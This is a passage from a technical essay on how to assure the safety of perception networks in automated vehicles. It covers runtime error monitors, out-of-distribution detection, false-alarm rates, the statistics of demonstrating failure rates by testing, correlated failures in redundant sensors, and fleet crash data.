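Cheng and colleagues emphasise the share of warnings that are correct, which rises as γ grows. For safety, the share of errors that the monitor catches matters more. At γ = 2, the monitor gives no warning on 99.4% of the digits, but it also misses 84% of the network's errors.

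The stop-sign result looks better but rests on little data. The paper gives no counts, but its percentages fit a sample of 240 images, with 79 warnings at γ = 0, of which 8 were for actual errors, and 11 warnings at γ = 3, of which 6 were. If these counts are right, the larger tolerance removed most of the false alarms and missed only two of the errors caught at γ = 0. But 6 out of 11 is compatible with a true share of errors among warnings anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

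The monitor warns only when a pattern is absent from the stored set, a guarantee that Cheng and colleagues expect to make certification easier. The network may still be right when the pattern is new.

### Other detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The activation pattern monitor is one of many out-of-distribution detectors, which are designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reviews the field. The main kinds differ in the signal they use.

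| Kind | Reason for a warning | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output-based | The highest class confidence is low, or a score combining all the class outputs is unusual | Networks can be confident about unfamiliar objects |
| Distance-based | The network's internal features are far from those of the training images | The features may not capture what is new about the image |
| Pattern- or range-based | Neurons form a new on-off pattern or leave the range of values seen in training | The result depends heavily on the chosen tolerance |
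| Reconstruction-based | A second network, trained to reproduce familiar images, reproduces this one badly | It may reproduce some unfamiliar images well |

Engineers also have to decide whether to judge an input's familiarity against the operational design domain (ODD) or the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, so the vehicle should not be driving where such signs are used. A rare European sign may hardly occur in the training data, but it is inside the ODD, so the vehicle has to cope with it.

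### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. When they brightened the photographs in a standard test set, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% after the mildest change and 37.9% after the strongest, so there is no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar.

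Their figures also show how a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would perform as a safety monitor. On 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 mildly brightened ones, the network would make 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened ones. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph and no originals would score 100% at detecting unfamiliar images, but 804 of its 1,000 warnings would be false alarms and it would miss 63 of the 259 errors.

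A monitor trained on the network's actual failures can do better than a standard out-of-distribution detector. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compare a detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and reject images on which the two do not match. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the detector finds 64.3% of the people. On the images their monitor accepts, it finds 84.5%, with the monitor's false-alarm rate set at 5%. When three standard out-of-distribution detectors are used to select the images instead, the figure is only about 65%.

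This advantage may not carry over to the road. On images with rain, snow or fog, it shrinks to 71.4% against roughly 68%. The score also rises when a monitor rejects crowded images, where a detector is more likely to miss somebody. Rejecting these images does not help the detector find more people, and a vehicle on a crowded street still has to avoid them.

Guérin and colleagues are right that unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for error. But a detector of unfamiliar inputs can also help detect when the vehicle has left its operational design domain. The evidence in a safety argument applies only within that domain, so nobody has shown that the network is reliable outside it, even if all its outputs there happen to be correct. The detector also needs no examples of failures, which are hard to collect for situations that nobody anticipated.

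### Errors caught and false alarms

The most useful measure of a safety monitor is the share of dangerous errors it catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Papers often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a random bad frame gets a higher warning score than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC averages over all alarm thresholds, including many that would be useless in a vehicle.

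Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, report both. Their monitor condenses the internal activity of a lidar detector, run on nuScenes recordings, into a few statistics per frame, such as the mean and the maximum. A small network uses the statistics from the last four frames to detect signs of a missed object. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. This happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15%.

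The monitor's AUROC is 0.704. The table shows what this means in practice, with the last column calculated from the number of frames.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | Other frames with a false alarm | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 64% | 80% |
| 95% | 76% | 82% |

Random alarms would be false 85% of the time. Low detector confidence was a worse warning than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, at least one of which the detector reports with high confidence. They present their monitor as a supplement to other evidence, which seems right given these figures.

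False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. Imagine a far better monitor that catches 90% of dangerous misses and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the seconds without one. Suppose a dangerous miss occurs in one second out of 10,000. A million seconds of driving, or about 278 hours, then contain 100 dangerous misses. The monitor catches 90 of them and raises 9,999 false alarms. In general, if p is the share of seconds with a dangerous miss, c the share of misses caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

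pc / (pc + (1 − p)f),

which is 0.9% here. The vehicle gets 36 false alarms an hour. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one every three hours. Improving the perception network makes this ratio worse. If misses become ten times rarer, the same monitor raises 9 correct alarms and still about 10,000 false ones.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the vehicle responds to them. Leaving a slightly larger gap to the car ahead 36 times an hour might be acceptable, but 36 emergency stops would be dangerous in themselves. A developer who reports a false-alarm rate should therefore also state what the vehicle does after an alarm.

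Explicit rules can produce far fewer false alarms. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) required a detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The detector broke this rule 31 times in 100 difficult drives in the CARLA simulator, and a monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives. They calculate that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% per drive, which would be about two an hour if each drive lasted a minute.

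The monitor's detection of 29 out of 31 failures is less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang used the same rule to define a failure and to build the monitor. In one case, the monitor flagged a failure when a pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared in the glare of the sun. It could not have done so if the detector had never found him. In the two failures it missed, the detector classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule for such cases, but it uses the pedestrian's true class, which the vehicle does not know on the road.

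### Field indicators after release

A monitor that is too unreliable to trigger braking can still be useful when developers add up its alarms across a fleet. If its false alarms rise from 1% of seconds during testing to 3% during the first winter, something has changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest treating frequent new activation patterns as a sign that the network may need an update. The cause may be harmless, such as snow on roofs, so developers still have to look at the recordings.

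Field indicators are most informative when they test a specific figure in the safety argument. Hodge and colleagues want monitoring to check that design assumptions still hold and to record any violation that would invalidate the safety case. Missed objects are difficult to monitor because there is still no ground truth, but later frames can partly replace it. For example, a pedestrian first detected at 15 metres was probably already in view at 40 metres and missed in the earlier frames.

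Suppose tests showed that the network detects 99% of pedestrians before they are within 40 metres. Of the next 2,000 pedestrians that the fleet detects at any distance, about 20 should be detected late. Suppose developers exclude pedestrians who stepped out from behind a parked car and still count 46 late detections. The 99% figure then almost certainly no longer holds, because a count this high would occur by chance less than once in a million times if the detections are independent. A count of 20 would be weaker evidence that the figure still holds, because the network may have missed other pedestrians completely, and they would not appear in the count.

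Early results from Taylor and colleagues show how quickly a figure can become invalid. They set a detector's confidence threshold so that it misses no more than 20% of objects on average. Their method chooses the highest threshold for which

(nR + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.2,

where n is the number of labelled images and R the average share of objects missed in them. The formula adds one imaginary image in which the detector misses everything, so with 99 images R may be at most 19.2%. The limit then holds on average for new images, but only if they come from the same conditions. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

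Lowering the threshold for night driving brought the miss rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. No planner could work with that many false boxes, so a manufacturer would have to improve the network, add another sensor or prohibit driving at night.

Manufacturers should decide before release which indicator value requires a response and what that response will be. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that covers immediate action, an assessment of the effects and a permanent remedy. If engineers retrain the network as the remedy, they also have to rebuild any activation pattern monitor, because its stored patterns were recorded with the old weights. The old alarm rate is then no longer a baseline for the new network.

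## Can a failure rate be demonstrated for a perception network?

Counting late detections across a fleet can show that a claimed figure is wrong, but a manufacturer has to show before release that perception fails rarely enough. The obvious way is to drive test vehicles for a long time and count failures.

Test driving can demonstrate modest failure rates, such as one failure in 1,000 hours. Without further assumptions, no affordable amount of test driving can demonstrate the far lower rates that a driverless vehicle needs. The assumption that would most reduce the driving needed is that different sensors fail independently, but verifying it takes about as much data as testing the whole system.

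### Three divided by the number of hours

Suppose a test fleet drives n hours without a failure. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−λn). Engineers can rule out any rate that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The limit lies where

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most 3/n.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 vehicles driving non-stop |
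|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,250 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

After 2,000 hours without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one failure in 667 hours, which is three times the average rate that Werling and colleagues estimate from the same record.

A single failure during the test raises the driving needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour from 30 million hours to 47 million. A vehicle that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing the test by driving 30 million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a vehicle needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target.

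In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic case against demonstrating such rates by testing. They considered software with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

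Developers could also try to extrapolate from the improvement they see as they fix bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. If engineers start with no opinion about the failure rate and then see T hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, highly recommends statistical testing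 at its most demanding level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to automated vehicles in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

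### What neural networks add to the problem

The large number of frames a camera records does not make up for a shortage of test hours. In 100 hours at 30 frames a second, a network processes 10.8 million frames. If it makes no mistake, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per frame. At 108,000 frames an hour, this equals 0.03 failures per hour, the same limit the rule gives when n is simply the 100 hours.

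Even the rate per frame is too optimistic, because the rule requires independent trials and consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If the 10.8 million frames contain 2,000 encounters with pedestrians, the test supports an upper bound of only 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the probability of a miss per encounter.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, allow for this by counting at most one frame for every one to ten metres driven. They estimate the cost of labelling enough frames to show that perception is safe. German roads had about one death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. In their most favourable case, the system must be ten times safer than human drivers, perception may account for half of the permitted risk, and labelling a frame takes five minutes at the minimum wage. The test then needs 1.5 trillion frames and costs €1.16 trillion,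 about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

Gottschalk and colleagues reject the cheaper option of labelling only the frames that contain other road users, because fatal accidents have begun in situations that looked harmless to people, and a direct test should not assume that such frames are safe. A manufacturer could relax this strict standard by checking a random sample of the discarded frames, but then the result would depend on how well that sample represents the rest.

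Failures also cluster in particular conditions. A thousand vehicles in one city can collect 30 million hours in three and a half years, but they all drive through the same three or four winters. If the network fails in a kind of freezing fog that occurs once a decade, the fleet may never encounter it. Adding vehicles in the same city would not expose the network to more winters. Butler and Finelli note that estimating reliability is even harder when the probability of failure changes over time, because engineers then have to estimate a curve instead of a single number.

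Retraining further shortens the time available for testing. If a manufacturer replaces the network every 90 days and wants to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ for each version, it needs nearly 14,000 vehicles driving non-stop. The manufacturer can run each new version on old recordings, but developers who see the results will gradually adapt the network to those recordings. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data.

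The argument about extrapolating from bug fixes is weaker for networks too. A programmer who fixes a bug usually leaves the rest of the program alone, whereas retraining can change every weight. The retrained network may detect the cyclists that the old one missed but miss others that the old one detected.

### Discounting by coverage or weighting by exposure

Cheng and colleagues briefly suggest that developers could allow for conditions missing from the tests by discounting a figure such as the MTBF, using the scenario coverage score as the discount factor. The RICC paper gives no details, but the simplest reading is that the two are multiplied.

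Suppose a manufacturer distinguishes dry from wet roads and day from night, and its fleet has these results:

| Condition | Test hours | Failures | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 8,000 | 4 | 0.0005 |
| Wet, day | 1,500 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Dry, night | 500 | 3 | 0.006 |
| Wet, night | 0 | – | unknown |

The fleet had ten failures in 10,000 hours, so the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1,000 hours. It covered three of the four combinations, so the discounted MTBF is 750 hours.

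The alternative is to weight each condition by how often it occurs in real use:

λ = Σ wᵢ × λᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of driving time in condition i and λᵢ the failure rate in it. The result depends on the customer.

| | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 90% | 40% |
| Wet, day | 8% | 15% |
| Dry, night | 2% | 35% |
| Wet, night | 0% | 10% |
| Failures per hour from the tested conditions | 0.00073 | 0.0026 |
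| MTBF | about 1,370 hours | at most about 385 hours |

The discounted figure of 750 hours is too pessimistic for customer A, who never encounters the missing condition. For customer B, it is almost twice the highest MTBF possible given these rates, and any failures on wet nights would lower the true MTBF further. If the network fails once in 100 hours on wet nights, for example, customer B's MTBF is about 280 hours.

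The discount is also easy to remove. If one test vehicle drives for an hour on a wet night without a failure, coverage rises to 100% and the discounted MTBF rises from 750 to 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, that hour shows only that the network fails at most three times an hour on wet nights.

Multiplying the MTBF by coverage doesn't give a meaningful failure rate, because a coverage of 75% always raises the estimated rate by a third, whether the missing quarter is harmless or deadly. The coverage score is still useful for finding the empty row in the table. Cheng and colleagues also suggest analysing the MTBF separately for each scenario. This is the better half of their proposal because the results can be used directly in the weighted sum.

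### Predicting performance in changed conditions

O'Brien, Goble and colleagues tested the weighted sum experimentally in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019). Their motivating example is a perception network that a company tests in Palo Alto but plans to use in Seattle. Weather statistics can supply the weights for Seattle before anyone drives there.

The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Three numbers described each situation: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the position of the goal. O'Brien and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations and divided the range of each number into ten parts, which gave 1,000 regions. For each region, they recorded the shares of successes, harmless failures and collisions. Overall, the robot succeeded in 90.35% of the simulations, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and collided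 in 5.47%.

They then defined four new sets of conditions, for example with slower obstacles or more distant goals. To predict the result for each set, they multiplied the result in every region by that region's new probability and added the products. The predictions were within two percentage points of the results from another 100,000 simulations per set.

Sorting failures by region also helped to prevent them. All collisions occurred when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. When O'Brien and colleagues capped the goal distance given to the network just below this value, collisions fell to 0.007%. Success rose to 95.19%, because the robot waited for the obstacle to pass and could then reach the original goal.

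These results support the formula, but the task was much easier to describe than a road. Three numbers described everything relevant except some sensor noise. With ten numbers, the same division would give ten billion regions, and the method needs at least one test in each. An error of two percentage points is also far too large for rare failures, since the earlier stop-sign calculation permitted only one miss in 25,000 signs, or 0.004%. O'Brien and colleagues left perception for future work because two images with the same description, such as "a tree in the rain", can have very different pixels.

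Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a finer version for image classifiers in 2021. They divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate two quantities:

- The operational profile gives the probability that an input in real use falls into this cell.
- Local robustness tests give the share of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong.

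The probability that the network misclassifies the next input is the sum, over all cells, of each cell's probability multiplied by the network's error rate in that cell. A cell with a probability of 0.001 and an error rate of 2% adds 2 × 10⁻⁵. A cell whose inputs never occur in real use adds nothing, however easily an attacker could fool the network there.

This allows robustness test results to be used in calculating a failure rate, which the confidence loss in the RICC paper does not. However, camera images have far too many cells to examine them all, so engineers have to sample some and extrapolate. They also have to estimate how often each kind of image occurs, and a small error in the frequency of a rare but dangerous kind can change the calculated failure rate considerably. Object detectors add a further difficulty because they output a list of boxes rather than a single label that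 is right or wrong.

### How much prior evidence can save

Bayesian statistics offers another way to reduce the amount of test driving needed. Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it, such as that an earlier version performed well or that the design has several layers of protection. They can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates.

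One kind of prior works like extra test hours. If engineers count their earlier knowledge as 29 million failure-free hours, they need only one million hours of real testing to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The calculation is correct, but 97% of the evidence then comes from the prior.

Zhao and other colleagues have applied a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, to road tests of automated vehicles. Assessors state only what they are willing to defend and assume the worst about everything else. In a simple version, they are 90% sure before the test that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸. For the remaining 10%, they assume the case that is hardest to detect, a rate just above the target of 10⁻⁷. After n hours without a failure, the odds that the vehicle meets the target are at least

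(0.9/0.1) × e^(9 × 10⁻⁸ × n).

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 8.3 million hours instead of 30 million. If the assessors are only 50% sure at the start, they need 33 million hours, slightly more than under the 3/n rule.

Prior evidence helps only if it is strong. A developer might try to justify the 90% with good scores for coverage, robustness and calibration, but nobody has shown that networks with such scores have failure rates below 10⁻⁸. An earlier network's record is better evidence if the developer can explain why retraining has not made the new network worse.

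### Failures that sensors share

Redundancy promises a much larger saving, but the savings that BMW and Mobileye expect from it depend on independence.

A small share of common failures is enough to spoil the result. In BMW's example of a three-sensor vote, each sensor misses a pedestrian with a probability of about 2/1,000. Suppose 1% of these misses have a cause that affects all three sensors at once. The probability of a shared miss is then

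0.01 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁵,

which is already almost twice the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ estimated for independent sensors. For the partly blocked lane, BMW's example permits a failure probability of only 5 × 10⁻⁷. To stay below this, no more than one miss in 4,000 could be common to all three sensors, even if they had no other way to fail together.

The 1,000 encounters in BMW's example are too few to reliably reveal shared misses. At a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a shared miss occurs once in 50,000 encounters on average, so there is a 98% chance of seeing none in 1,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁷ would take 6 million encounters without a shared miss. Testing the complete vote at the same confidence would take just as many.

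Gottschalk and colleagues give a general formula for two channels that each fail with a small probability p. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is about

ρp + p².

The two channels in Weast's calculation each fail once in 10⁴ hours. If a critical situation arises once an hour and the channels' failures have a correlation of just 0.01, both channels fail together about once in 10⁶ hours, which is ten times as often as his target of once in 10⁷ hours.

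Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or small photographs, then measured how strongly the failures of the two networks in each pair were correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two networks always fail on the same images.

| | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data | 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
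| Different training data | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.65 to 0.66 |

A different architecture hardly changed the correlation. Different training data lowered it, which supports BMW's decision to train its sensor channels on separate datasets, but it remained far above 0.01. On the quarter of images where the networks were most certain, the correlation was at least 0.94. Some of this could come from wrong labels, since two networks that agree on the right answer both count as wrong if the label is wrong.

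Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but each network became worse at its task. They also gave the networks images of three-dimensional digits seen from different directions, as a simple imitation of different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the hoped-for saving in test data.

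The experiments do not show how strongly camera and radar failures correlate in a vehicle, as Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge. The networks misclassified between 9% and 34% of the images, and a radar measures something physically different from a camera. Neither BMW's framework nor Mobileye's account of its two channels gives a measured correlation between sensor failures. Anyone who multiplies the sensors' failure probabilities must still show that the correlation is low enough, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli made the same objection in 1993 to relying on several separately written versions of a program, because no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

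### How BMW deals with dependence

Werling and colleagues do not claim that their sensors are fully independent. They give the example of stationary objects, which can be hard for both radar and lidar to distinguish from the background. If both sensors miss an object, a two-out-of-three vote fails even if the camera works perfectly.

Their main remedy is to estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazard scenario. If the scenario involves a stationary vehicle, they test all three sensors on stationary vehicles, so the calculation includes the higher miss rates. They also split the data by any other common cause they can identify.

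In a hypothetical example, each sensor misses 1.1% of objects in low sun, which accounts for 10% of encounters, and 0.1% otherwise. Each sensor's average miss rate is therefore 0.2%.

| Calculation | Probability that the vote fails |
|---|---|
| Using the average miss rate of 0.2% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Calculating low sun and other conditions separately | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The sensors fail independently within each condition, but the vote fails more than three times as often as the average failure rate implies, because all three are weak at the same time.

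Splitting the data leaves fewer encounters for each estimate. Of 1,000 encounters, only 100 would be in low sun. Even if no sensor missed anything in those 100, BMW's formula would give each sensor a miss probability of 1/102. The low-sun encounters alone would then add 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimated failure probability. Engineers can improve this estimate by staging more tests in low sun, but only if they have identified low sun as a common cause.

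Reliability engineering has general models for unidentified causes, with a parameter for the share of common failures, such as the 1% above. Werling and colleagues mention these models but note that the parameter is hard to estimate because the failures are rare. They also assume in their example that the vehicle detects extreme weather and hands over to the driver or stops, so the safety of the vote depends partly on a monitor.

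Some shared causes of failure lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system merges it, and calibration faults that shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally. A test that examines each sensor's recordings separately could miss both kinds of fault.

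The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions that the sensors cover. A vehicle may have three kinds of sensor facing forward but only one that can detect a cyclist beside the rear wheel. A failure probability calculated for a vote among the three forward sensors would not apply to detecting that cyclist.

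### What fleet crash data show

Driverless vehicles have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, published an analysis of 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on comparable roads (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%).

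This is good evidence that the vehicles crashed less often than human drivers in those cities, although it comes from the company and depends on how well the human benchmark matches the roads. It is weaker evidence about deaths alone, because 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo's fleet has driven much further since then.

Crash data do not provide a failure rate for perception. In many crashes, another driver hits the automated vehicle, and when the automated vehicle is at fault, the cause may be its planning or its prediction of what others will do. US regulations require companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, but the reports do not normally establish which module failed. Most perception failures cause no crash and so never appear in the data.

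Even if perception had caused no crashes in the 56.7 million miles, the record would not demonstrate the target rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. At an average of 20 mph, that distance takes about 2.8 million hours, so the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, ten times the target. That limit would apply to cameras, lidar, radar and maps together, and to a mixture of software versions, so another manufacturer could not use it for its own camera network.

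A company could obtain a perception failure rate from the same miles if it labelled a random sample of its recordings. It would have to count the road users relevant to the vehicle's path and how many of them each sensor missed, including those that another sensor detected in time. The same count would show how often two sensors missed the same road user, the figure missing from calculations for redundant systems.
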